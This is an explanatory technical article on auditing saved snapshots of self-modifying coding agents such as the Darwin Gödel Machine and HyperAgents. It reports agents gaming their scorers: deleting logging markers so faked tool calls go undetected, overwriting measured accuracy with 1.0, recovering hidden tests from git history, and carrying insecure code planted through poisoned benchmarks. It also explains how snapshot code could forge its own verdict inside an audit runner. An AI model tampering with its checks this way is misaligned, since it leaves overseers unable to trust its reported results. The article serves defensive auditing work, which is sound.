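# Auditing self-modifying agents without executing their code on the host machine

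## What agent snapshots are and how an audit runner uses them

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. The code around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Some agents can edit their own harness. Researchers run these agents inside an evolution loop, a program that picks one version of the agent, has its code changed, scores the result and stores it. The saved code of one version is a snapshot. An archive holds the snapshots, along with their scores and a link from each to its parent. The chain of ancestors from the first agent to a given snapshot is that snapshot's lineage.

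A single experiment can leave behind hundreds of these programs, most of which no person wrote or reviewed. Auditing them means finding out what they do and whether their recorded scores are correct. An auditor with snapshots from several loops will want one tool, an audit runner, to handle them all. The auditor has to decide whether the runner may execute the code on its own host, meaning the machine and operating system that also hold the runner's files, keys and verdicts. That decision depends on exactly what a loop saves and what it means to run something "on the host".

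### The evolution loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind for coding agents. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite on a benchmark. It starts from one agent, a small Python code base around a language model with fixed parameters. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files.

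The loop starts each iteration by choosing a parent at random from the eligible agents in the archive, with probability proportional to a weight w = s × h. The factor s = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with the agent's benchmark score α, and h = 1/(1 + n) falls with n, the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05, and one that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. Lineages therefore pass through mediocre versions quite often. The best agent from the main experiment, for example, has two ancestors that scored below their own parents. An auditor who looks only at the top scorers can miss the version in which a piece of inherited code first appeared.

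Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then writes up one improvement as a GitHub issue, a ticket developers use to request a change. The parent edits its own code to resolve the issue, as it would for any other coding task, and the edited version is the child.

The loop tests each child in stages to save money. The first 10 tasks check whether the child can still edit a code base, and children that pass get 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. The loop stores the child with its score if the child runs and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise.

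A DGM run has 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, which leaves about 41 snapshots besides the original. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

In the DGM, the step that writes the improvement request is fixed code that the agent cannot change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change it. Each snapshot holds a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. Parent selection and scoring stayed fixed in the main experiments. Runs lasted 80, 100 or 200 iterations depending on the subject, and the team ran each method five times, so one method in a 100-iteration experiment could generate up to 500 programs.

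### What a loop saves

A snapshot contains only part of an agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into assets such as memory, skills and tools, an architecture that includes the harness, and the model's parameters. DGM and HyperAgents snapshots cover the assets and the architecture. The model stays with its provider, and the snapshot contains only the code that calls it. Any recorded score therefore applies to a snapshot combined with a specific model. For example, the DGM agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of 200 tasks when Zhang and colleagues switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33.0% when they switched it to o3-mini.

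Both systems record a new version as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove from the parent's code and the lines to add. To rebuild an agent, an auditor needs the original code base and every patch along the lineage, in order. The documentation page *evolution loop* describes the procedure for HyperAgents. The loop starts a fresh container (a group of processes with its own view of files and network) that holds the original repository and the software it depends on. It applies the ancestors' patches with the standard Unix tool `patch` and commits the result. Up to this point, it has only edited text. It then runs the rebuilt parent's meta agent for up to six hours to produce the child's patch. Finally, it imports the child's task agent and meta agent to check that they load. An auditor who only needs to rebuild the snapshot can leave out the meta agent's run. The import check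 also runs snapshot code, because importing a Python file executes the statements at its top level.

Each run stores the files that make this possible in one directory. According to *generate loop*, another page of the same documentation, each generation has a folder with its patch, a metadata file and the meta agent's chat history. The archive file lists only generation numbers, so an auditor has to use the metadata to find the patches that make up a lineage. The HyperAgents loop also appends every generation to the archive, including those that failed to load, and marks in the metadata which ones may serve as parents. An audit tool therefore can't assume that every stored version works, as it could with a DGM archive.

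A rebuilt agent can also lack packages or data it needs. The DGM prompts agents to list new packages in a requirements file instead of installing them directly, so a late snapshot may need packages that the original environment lacks. Some agents also save data while they run. One HyperAgents version gained a performance tracker that loads its history from a JSON file in the output directory. If the patches contain the tracker but not the file, the rebuilt agent starts with an empty history and may well behave differently.

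Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), an earlier system by Hu, Lu and Clune, stores much less. A fixed meta agent writes each new agent as a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, while the helper code for calling the model stays the same. The snapshot is the text of that function. To run it, a program compiles the text and attaches the function to the helper code, without needing the agent's ancestors. Python's built-in `exec` can compile the text in one line, inside whatever program calls it. ADAS snapshots are therefore the easiest to run again, and probably the most likely to be run inside the audit runner itself.

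*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the opposite end of the scale, which evolves OpenClaw, a production agent with messaging channels, plugins and persistent user data. MOSS can change any part of this large code base, though it does so through successive edits rather than a full rewrite. An external coding agent makes each change as a single commit, and a build step turns the whole code base into a container image, a packaged file system from which containers can be started. The snapshot is in effect that image plus the commit behind it, and running it means starting a container. To test its own candidates, MOSS starts several short-lived containers, gives the agent the tasks it had failed, and scores the new answers. The user's sessions, memory and credentials are on a separate volume that the test containers do not get, so here too the stored code is only part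 of the agent that users dealt with.

### The audit runner

An audit runner takes snapshots from many loops, examines each through the same interface and records a verdict. It is generic if its code contains nothing specific to a particular agent. A minimal interface might have four operations: rebuild the snapshot, give it a task and a working directory, collect the output, and stop it at a time limit. Each storage format still needs a small adapter. For the DGM, the adapter would apply the patches and call `forward()`, which is the agent's entry point according to the DGM's own prompts. For MOSS, it would start the image and send a message. The runner's code stays the same regardless of which tools the agent uses or how often it calls a model.

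The first agent in the HyperAgents experiments scored 0.0 at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers because its answers were not in the required format. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and say it does not show that the model lacks reviewing ability. A generic runner can produce a similar zero if it presents tasks in a form the snapshot was not given while it evolved. When a score is surprisingly low, an auditor should therefore check the raw output first.

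The most obvious use of a runner is to check whether a snapshot reproduces its recorded score. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, comes with 81 source snapshots from 27 lineages, and all 81 hosted validations report score agreement. The release includes a fingerprint of each snapshot, a short code computed from its contents. An auditor can use it to confirm that the program under test is the one that earned the score.

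A rerun can't be expected to reproduce a score exactly when the model generates new answers each time. The DGM ran its models at temperature 1.0, which leaves a lot of randomness in the answers. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks on average, and the outcomes are independent, chance alone can give its score a standard deviation of up to √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, between runs. With 200 tasks, the figure is 3.5. Choosing the "best" agent in an archive by the highest of many noisy scores also biases that score upward, so a rerun will tend to come out somewhat lower even if nobody did anything wrong.

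A loop that selects for benchmark scores may never test for safe behaviour on new tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports agents whose safety alignment degraded as they accumulated memory, and others that introduced vulnerabilities while creating and reusing tools. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents, but they were monitoring scores and code changes on coding work. Someone has to run a snapshot to learn how it responds to unfamiliar requests.

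An auditor who finds something bad will want to know when it entered the lineage. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers the released materials of five systems and reports harness tampering in all of them. In the two long-horizon systems, some early tampering remained in the ancestry of the final agents for dozens of iterations. If a behaviour persists once it appears, the auditor can find its origin by binary search, testing the middle ancestor and then the middle of whichever half remains. This takes about six tests for a lineage of 50. If the behaviour comes and goes, binary search is unreliable, and the auditor has to test every ancestor or read the patches in order.

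Some of these questions depend more on good records than on execution. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) lists audit queries and the records each requires. The queries include which agent version produced a given result, whether the evaluator changed before the system accepted that result, and whether the high scorers in an archive all exploit one loophole. The runner cannot answer any of these from a single snapshot's code, because it also needs the archive's parent links and logs.

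### Three meanings of "on the host"

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. One process normally cannot read another's memory. Processes rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to operate the disk and network. To open a file, make a network connection or start another program, a process sends the kernel a request called a system call. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, then carries out the request or rejects it.

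Snapshot code is least isolated when it runs inside the runner's own process, as it does when the runner imports a snapshot's Python files or passes an ADAS function to `exec`. The code then shares the runner's memory, so it could read a key or change a verdict there without making a system call.

A runner can instead start the snapshot as a separate process under the host's kernel. The two then don't share memory, but the same kernel handles their system calls, and an ordinary process usually has the runner's file permissions. Containers also use the host's kernel, though they limit what the processes inside can see and reach.

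A snapshot running in a virtual machine sends its system calls to the virtual machine's own kernel, not the host's. It still runs on the same physical machine as the runner, so the two share the hardware and the hypervisor that divides it between them. Running the snapshot entirely off the host requires a second computer.

An agent described as running "in a sandbox" could have run under any of these arrangements. The HyperAgents team used Docker, a common container program. The setup instructions in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository's README also include Docker, along with a warning that the program executes untrusted, model-generated code. On a Linux machine with Docker's usual settings, such snapshots run outside the loop's process but under the host's kernel. MOSS combines two arrangements. Cai and colleagues run the coding agent that edits the source as an ordinary process on the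 host, because it needs the shell and the network there, and they run the edited OpenClaw in containers.

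## Why an audit runner should not execute snapshots on the host

A snapshot that runs on the host, either inside the runner's process or as an ordinary process beside it, can usually reach the API keys for paid model calls, the other snapshots, the held-out tests and the verdicts. It can damage or copy them even if nobody intends harm. The cause could be a careless tool, an edit that the loop kept because it raised a score, or code from outside.

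### What the host holds

Model keys are often the easiest credentials to reach. In the DGM repository's README, Zhang and colleagues tell users to put their OpenAI and Anthropic keys in `~/.bashrc`, which the shell runs when a session starts. Every program the user then starts from that shell receives the keys, and any program under the same account can read the file. They also suggest adding the user to the `docker` group if Docker reports a permission error. On a standard Linux installation, a snapshot running under that account can then start a container that mounts the host's whole disk with administrator rights.

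The other snapshots matter because a change to one stored patch alters every descendant that the auditor later rebuilds from it. HyperAgents snapshots are especially likely to modify such files. Zhang and colleagues describe a meta agent that receives the location of the agent's code and of earlier evaluation results, and is asked to modify any part of that code. If the runner mistakenly gives it the directory that holds the auditor's master copy, it will edit that copy.

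Held-out tests are tasks or answers that the auditor withholds so that an agent can't score well by looking them up. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that both HyperAgents and the DGM leaked such tests on one type of coding benchmark. The systems gave the agent a git repository reset to a state without the tests, but a later commit in the repository's history still contained them. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the hidden tests and the reference solution from that history while working inside a container. On the host, where the tests sit in ordinary folders, an agent could find them even more easily.

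A read-only mount prevents a program from changing these files, but the program can still read any key or test that the mount includes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports running another self-improving coding agent in containers with no network access and with read-only mounts of the host file system. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a self-improving research agent, in which scorers, private test data and credentials are never mounted where the agent runs.

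### How a snapshot can change its own verdict

Suppose the runner imports a snapshot, calls its `forward()` function and passes the output to a function named `score`. In Python, a function's name is an entry in a table that any code in the same process can edit. One line in the snapshot can replace `score` with a function that always returns 1.0, and the runner will record a perfect result. The runner's source file stays unchanged, so inspecting it later will reveal nothing wrong.

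Giving the function an obscure name doesn't help much, because a snapshot can use Python's standard library to list the objects in memory and read its caller's local variables. It can also register code to run when the process exits, after the runner has written its report, or start a background thread that keeps working after `forward()` returns. Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside, so a time limit inside the process won't reliably stop the thread.

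Starting the snapshot as a separate process removes the shared memory, but a snapshot running under the runner's account can still overwrite the verdict file. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* illustrates how little code such tampering takes with a mostly harmless change to a harness, in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

A forged pass is arguably worse for an audit than a wiped disk, because it looks exactly like a real pass. The auditor will notice a wiped disk and restore it from a backup.

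### Accidents

The DGM README warns that overtly malicious actions are "highly unlikely" under the project's settings and with its models, but that the code "may still behave destructively due to limitations in model capability or alignment". For example, the first DGM agent's file tool takes absolute paths, and its `edit` command overwrites the whole file. If the agent runs on the host, a path that would point to a copy of the task's repository inside a container may instead point to somebody's work, and an edit would overwrite it.

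Evolution selects only weakly against agents that damage the machine they run on. If an agent deletes files outside its task in a disposable container, its score doesn't change. The behavior can therefore persist unnoticed for many generations and first do damage when an auditor runs the agent on the host.

A snapshot run on a host without time or spending limits could also accidentally fill the disk or run up a large bill. Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on each DGM execution to reduce the risk of exhausting the machine's resources, and *Infinity Machine* stops an agent at its next model call once it has spent its budget.

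Agents also write tools that are unsafe in less obvious ways. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent had to extract an ordinary archive file and could save the tool it wrote to do so. It then had to extract an archive that might contain a path such as `../etc/passwd`, which makes a tool that doesn't check paths write outside the intended folder. Across all 25 pairs, the agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, either because the saved tool was vulnerable or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Each pair targeted a known type of vulnerability, so ordinary snapshots probably do better. Still, an archive of several hundred snapshots can be expected to contain some tools of this kind.

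### Selection for score

An evolution loop keeps changes that raise the score, whether or not they improve the agent. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a separate 150-iteration run of the DGM meant to stop the model from inventing tool calls. The model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log at each real tool call, and the scorer checked whether the model had imitated those markers in its own text.

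One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scorer had nothing left to detect. The best agent that made real progress on the problem scored 1.67. Such edits do not seem rare. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* reports that a model auditor flagged tampering in 63.1% of DGM iterations and 73.6% of HyperAgents iterations.

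Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and they report that this sort of cheating happened more often when the functions were visible. A runner that executes snapshots on the host also leaves its scorer visible. An agent that has evolved to look for shortcuts may well find one there, even though nobody designed it to attack an audit.

### Contamination from outside

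Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could plant unwanted behaviour in a self-modifying agent by supplying a malicious benchmark. They took the idea from a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself. In their threat model, the attacker controls the benchmark but cannot edit the agent's code or the language model.

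Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark has five tasks that ask for code to fetch a page over HTTPS. Such code normally checks the server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. In the poisoned version, the test servers present certificates that fail this check, so an agent can pass only by turning the check off. The clean version is identical except that the certificates are valid. After evolving agents on one version or the other, they gave each agent ten ordinary fetching tasks, three times each, and counted how many of the 30 solutions turned the check off.

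They did this with the DGM, HyperAgents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a system by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison that improves along a single lineage. The table gives the count for each run.

| System | Model | Unsafe solutions out of 30, poisoned runs | Unsafe solutions out of 30, clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
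| DGM, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | none reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | none reported |
| HyperAgents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The DGM rows come from runs with a modified prompt. The standard DGM prompt asks for general improvements and discourages fixes for specific tasks, and in preliminary experiments it never led to the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno therefore removed those instructions and encouraged the agent to write tools that generate reusable code. They acknowledge that a real attacker could not make this change. The original prompt probably offered some protection, while the attacks on SICA and HyperAgents worked without any prompt changes.

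Of the five vulnerabilities that Roesner and Kohno first considered, three failed preliminary tests because the model either already wrote the unsafe code without any poisoning or corrected the problem when it proposed a tool. A hidden backdoor in a data handler got further, but it worked in only one DGM run, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions, and never in SICA or HyperAgents. The attack seems to work best when the unsafe code is a familiar idiom, the benchmark requires it, and it causes no visible failure on normal tasks. With only one or two runs per condition, the study can't show how often a given attack would succeed.

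Where the contamination took hold, it was hard to remove. Roesner and Kohno continued evolving one poisoned agent from each system on the clean benchmark, and 28 to 30 of the 30 solutions were still unsafe. A general security benchmark did no better. Only a benchmark they designed against this particular poison helped much, reducing the number of unsafe solutions to 8 for the DGM and 0 for the other two systems.

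These agents wrote insecure code for other people, but none attacked the machine it ran on. The study is still relevant to an auditor because it shows that someone with no access to the evolution loop can influence what ends up in a snapshot, and that the effect can outlast the benchmark that caused it. It is an open question whether the same method could plant code that harms a host, and the weak backdoor results suggest that would be harder.

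Agents can also bring in harmful code directly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a test in which researchers inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to package each sample as a tool. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused most often, rejecting 27 samples (7.28%). Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 2.70%, and GPT-4o refused one sample. Adding an instruction to assess safety first raised the refusal rate to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so both still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples. Newer models may do better. The result matters most for loops that let agents download code, so an auditor should find out whether a snapshot's ancestors had network access.

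### Running code without meaning to

An auditor who has decided not to run snapshots on the host can still run them by mistake, because several routine steps execute code as a side effect.

An audit runner most commonly executes snapshot code by importing a module, even if only to check whether `forward()` exists. If the module is inside a package, Python first runs the `__init__.py` file of every package above it. If someone starts Python with the `-m` option from the snapshot's folder, Python searches that folder before its own standard library, so a snapshot file called `json.py` will run when the runner imports the standard `json` module.

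Installing a snapshot's requirements can also run code. When `pip`, Python's package installer, gets a package as source code, it runs the package's build script. A prebuilt package avoids that step, but it can install a `.pth` file. Every time Python starts, it executes any line in that file that begins with `import`. Since DGM agents can add packages to their requirements file, an auditor who installs those requirements on the host can end up running outside code that an agent added.

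Even listing a project's tests can execute its code. The common tool `pytest` finds tests by importing the test files and any configuration file named `conftest.py`. It also does this with the `--collect-only` option, which is supposed to list tests without running them. One influential DGM agent, node 24, added a test file that begins by importing the agent's own file-editing tool, so listing the tests in that snapshot executes part of the agent.

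Data files can also contain code. Python's `pickle` format stores objects as a series of instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call any function that Python can import, with any arguments. Loading a pickle file from a snapshot is therefore as risky as running the snapshot. JSON files hold only data, so they don't have this problem. YAML, a format for configuration files, can be safe or unsafe depending on which function loads it. In a further experiment, Roesner and Kohno again used the altered prompt, and a poisoned benchmark led a DGM agent to choose the unsafe function in all 30 of its solutions. If a snapshot that uses the unsafe function loads a hostile configuration file on the host, whoever wrote the file can run commands there.

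### How the risk adds up

Even a small risk per snapshot becomes substantial across an archive. Suppose each snapshot has a 0.1% chance of damaging the host and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one incident in 400 snapshots is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^400 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. The 0.1% is an assumption, as nobody has measured the real rate. With 0.01% per snapshot, the total would be about 4%, and with 1% it would be about 98%.

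The independence assumption doesn't hold for an archive, because snapshots inherit code. All the agents in a DGM run descend from one original, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* warns that an erroneous or adversarial edit can persist in later descendants. Suppose the 400 snapshots form 20 families of 20, and in each family either every snapshot causes damage or none does. If each family has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the probability of at least one incident falls to about 2%. But an incident would involve 20 snapshots instead of one, so the expected number of harmful snapshots is still 0.4.

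But selection can raise the risk. If a harmful edit also raises the score, the loop will more often choose snapshots containing it as parents, and the edit will spread. Suppose it reaches 200 of the 400 snapshots, and each of those has a 1% chance of causing damage when the auditor runs it. The probability of at least one incident is then about 87%. The risk for a real archive could therefore be above or below 33%.

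Snapshots in the same family share inherited code, so a hundred uneventful runs within one family are little evidence that other families are safe. If one snapshot causes an incident, the auditor has reason to suspect every relative that shares the code. On a shared host, the auditor also has reason to doubt the verdicts stored there, including those for unrelated snapshots.

### Two objections

Zhang and colleagues found no malicious code in the DGM's agents, but this doesn't show that such code is too unlikely to justify avoiding host execution. Finding no incidents in a run of 80 agents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at that confidence would take around 3,000 independent snapshots without an incident, and related snapshots provide less evidence than independent ones.

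The README's reassurance also applies only to the project's own settings and models, and an audit often changes both. An auditor may send harmful requests to test whether the agent refuses them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it accumulated memory from earlier tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. If an agent like that has a shell on the host, the audit itself could cause damage. The objection is more persuasive when someone reruns a few snapshots from their own loop on the original tasks, and the agents never had network access. Even then, accidents and forged scores remain possible.

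Using a disposable host, such as a rented virtual machine or a spare laptop, and erasing it afterwards deals well with damaged files but leaves other risks. A snapshot can copy a model key stored on the machine elsewhere before the disk is erased, so the auditor would have to keep keys off the machine. If the runner and its scorer are on the same machine, a snapshot can still change its own verdict before the auditor copies the results. If several snapshots use the machine in turn, one can leave behind files that affect the next.

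A disposable host therefore works only if it holds no keys, held-out tests or verdicts, has tightly limited network access, and starts fresh for each snapshot. The runner and everything it protects are then elsewhere, so the disposable machine is no longer the host in the sense meant here. *Infinity Machine* describes much the same arrangement, in which every agent that proposes changes and every scorer gets a fresh container or hosted sandbox with the network off by default.

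## What can be checked by reading a snapshot without running it

An auditor can learn a good deal from a snapshot before running it. Its files are mostly text, and a program on the host can rebuild, parse and compare them without executing them, as long as it avoids imports and installs that run code as a side effect.

### Rebuilding the files as data

To rebuild a DGM or HyperAgents snapshot, the auditor copies the original code base into an empty folder and applies the patches along the lineage in order. The version-control program Git can do this with `git apply`, which edits the files without running them. But a faulty or hostile patch can name a file elsewhere on the host. In 2015 Git's maintainer, Hamano, made the command reject such patches by default. His first version could still follow a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) out of the folder, and he left that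 gap for later changes to close. An auditor should use a current version of Git and list any links that a patch creates. The folder should also start without any `.git` directory from the archive, because some settings there make ordinary Git commands start other programs.

The HyperAgents loop applies diffs with `patch`, which will make a change even if the surrounding lines differ slightly from those in the diff. `git apply` is stricter and rejects such a change. If it rejects a diff that the loop accepted, the auditor has to find out where `patch` put the lines, or the rebuilt snapshot may differ from the one that was scored.

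Other formats need less work. An ADAS function goes straight into a text file, and an auditor can unpack a MOSS image like any other archive without starting a container.

Next, the auditor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file. Storing the hashes with the verdict records exactly which code was audited. The auditor can also compare them with the parent's hashes to find identical files, which don't need to be read twice, but a match is not evidence that the code is safe.

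### Parsing and listing capabilities

Python's standard library includes a parser, `ast.parse`, which turns source text into a syntax tree, a nested structure with a node for each import, function definition, call and so on. It stops before producing runnable code, so nothing in the file executes. But the Python documentation's *ast* page warns that a large or complex enough string can crash the interpreter. To keep one bad file from ending the whole audit, the runner should parse each file in a separate process with memory and time limits, and record a crash as a finding about that file.

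Code can parse successfully and still not work. In an example from the Python documentation, the line `return 42` produces a valid syntax tree but won't compile because it isn't inside a function. The tree also covers only Python source, while a snapshot may contain shell scripts, prompts and compiled modules. The runner should list every file it couldn't parse, so that a clean result for the Python files isn't mistaken for a clean result overall.

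The runner can use the syntax tree to list the modules a snapshot imports and the calls that start programs, open network connections, read environment variables or load more code. A tree is better for this than a text search. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which examines malicious agent skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load), describes a scanner that raised a code-injection alert for `re.compile()`. That function only prepares a text pattern, but the scanner's rule matched any call named `compile`. According to the paper, at most 1.1% of the scanner's alerts were correct. In a syntax tree, `re.compile` and Python's built-in `compile` are different nodes. Some ambiguity remains, because a program can give a dangerous function a harmless name.

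Alert counts don't reliably distinguish malicious code from benign code. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the pattern-matching tool YARA raised an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones. Alert counts would probably be no more useful for agent snapshots. Every DGM agent starts with a shell tool and a file editor, so a scanner that flags command execution will flag every agent in the archive.

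A scanner can also find nothing in a harmful package. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), no scanner had raised an alert for 24.3% of the 206 skills that a public registry had judged malicious. The registry's own system had relied on other evidence, such as where the package came from. For a snapshot, the equivalent evidence is in the archive's parent links and logs. Zhang and colleagues' repository links to the model output logs from the DGM experiments, so an auditor can read what those agents did during evolution without rerunning them.

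### Comparing a snapshot with its parent

A child's capability list is more informative when the runner leaves out the items already on its parent's list. If both can run shell commands but only the child has a network library, the auditor has one new item to explain. The runner should also report what the child no longer has, since an edit can do harm by removing a check.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) recommends asking whether a flagged operation supports the skill's intended function. In the DGM, a separate model describes each improvement before the parent makes it, so an auditor can compare the change with that description. For example, a network library makes sense in a change meant to download documentation but needs an explanation in one meant to improve how the agent views files.

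This comparison also keeps the reading manageable. An auditor of a DGM archive with 41 new snapshots can read the original agent once and then 41 patches. But some problems only become visible over several generations. For example, one patch may add a function that nothing calls, and a patch ten generations later may call it. An auditor can see both changes together by comparing each snapshot with the original agent as well as with its parent.

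### Review by a language model

After these mechanical steps, a language model can review the patch, with the parent's files for context. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Xing Wang, Xiaoyi Zhang and Jie Shao measure how well models do this. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks one of seven obligations, such as the requirement that a stored record match the result it represents. The editing model's intent and the edit's effect on the score don't matter, so an honest mistake can count.

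The edits in real archives have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues made their own test cases. They took recorded changes from the DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow (a system that searches for better arrangements of model calls) and had GPT-5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of extra edits for each change. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. Since the same model wrote both, an auditor can't find the bad edit by recognising the model's style.

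The auditor models were tested on two tasks. In classification, the model gets specific lines and decides whether they have been tampered with. In localisation, it gets the whole change and has to find the tampered lines, which is closer to a real audit. The table shows five of the ten auditors tested, with the cost of one full localisation run.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits located | Benign edits flagged | Localisation cost |
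|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Random guessing scores 49.6% on classification. The fine-tuned Qwen model finds most of the tampering, but only because it flags nearly everything. Luna looks like the best value for a large archive, although it misses a quarter of the tampered edits. A simple classifier that relies on the words in an edit scores below random guessing on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so telling the two edits in a pair apart evidently takes some understanding of the code.

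The models were much worse at explaining what was wrong than at locating it. When locating edits, Opus 5 named the correct obligation for 55.2% of the tampered snapshots, counting those it missed as errors. An auditor can use a model's line numbers to decide where to look, but should be more sceptical of its explanation.

Scores on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and reported separately on the 703 that came from real registries. The scanning service VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full set and 87.9% of those from registries, and the ranking of the scanners almost reversed between the two sets. Luna could also do better or worse on edits that arise naturally.

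### How common is tampering in real archives?

Wang and colleagues then ran Luna on the published records of real runs. The first two numerical columns below are their results. The last column, calculated from Luna's 6.3% false-positive rate, shows the number of benign edits per iteration at which false alarms alone would flag the same share of iterations.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Benign edits needed |
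|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | about 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | about 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | about 15 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | about 3 |

The 6.3% applies to a single edit, and one iteration can contain many. If false alarms are independent, the probability that Luna flags a change with ten benign edits and no tampering is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 0.48,

or about 48%. A large part of the DGM's 63.1% could therefore be false alarms.

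The share of flagged iterations that are false alarms depends on how many edits each iteration contains. Suppose every tampered iteration in the DGM contains one tampered edit, which Luna detects 74.9% of the time, and every iteration contains the same number of benign edits. With five benign edits per iteration, a true tampering rate of about 65% would produce the observed 63.1%. With ten, a rate of 39% would produce the same result, and with fifteen, a rate of 3% would. The flagged share alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

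The ADAS result is harder to explain this way. If each iteration had 29 benign edits, Luna should have reported about 1.8 false findings per iteration, but it reported 1.12 findings in total. Independent false alarms don't fit that pattern well, though repeated ones might if Luna flags the same harmless feature in nearly every ADAS agent.

The 6.3% false-alarm rate may also not be the right one to use. It comes from benign edits that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote as counterparts to tampered ones, and these may look more suspicious than ordinary edits. If so, the true rate would be lower and more of the findings would be real. The measurement also ignores flags on the original lines of each change, where nobody knew the right answer.

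Wang and colleagues report manually checking the quality of a subset of the artificial cases. They also inspected a sample of Luna's localisation predictions to see whether its performance carried over to natural edits. The details are in a supplement, and the main text gives no error rate for the sample, so the figures are best read as the share of iterations in which Luna flagged something.

The same caution applies to their results on inheritance. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM, compared with 0.3 in AFlow. Some of the findings in HyperAgents and the DGM dated from the first ten iterations. The ADAS records don't contain enough information to reconstruct parent links. An auditor who confirms one of Luna's early findings by hand can apply the result to every descendant that still has the code. A false alarm about an early edit is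 also counted again in each of those descendants.

### Code that isn't in the files

Some of an agent's behavior comes from code that doesn't exist until the agent runs. A coding agent's shell tool may contain a line such as `subprocess.run(command)`, where `command` holds whatever the model has just written. An auditor can learn from this line that the agent can run commands, but not which ones it will run. The same problem arises when an agent writes a new tool during a task or downloads a script.

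In *MalSkills* (2026), a scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious. Deciding whether a skill was malicious often required the code it would fetch later, or more information about where it would run. An auditor who finds code in a snapshot that downloads a file can download the file and read it without running it, but the server may send something different next time.

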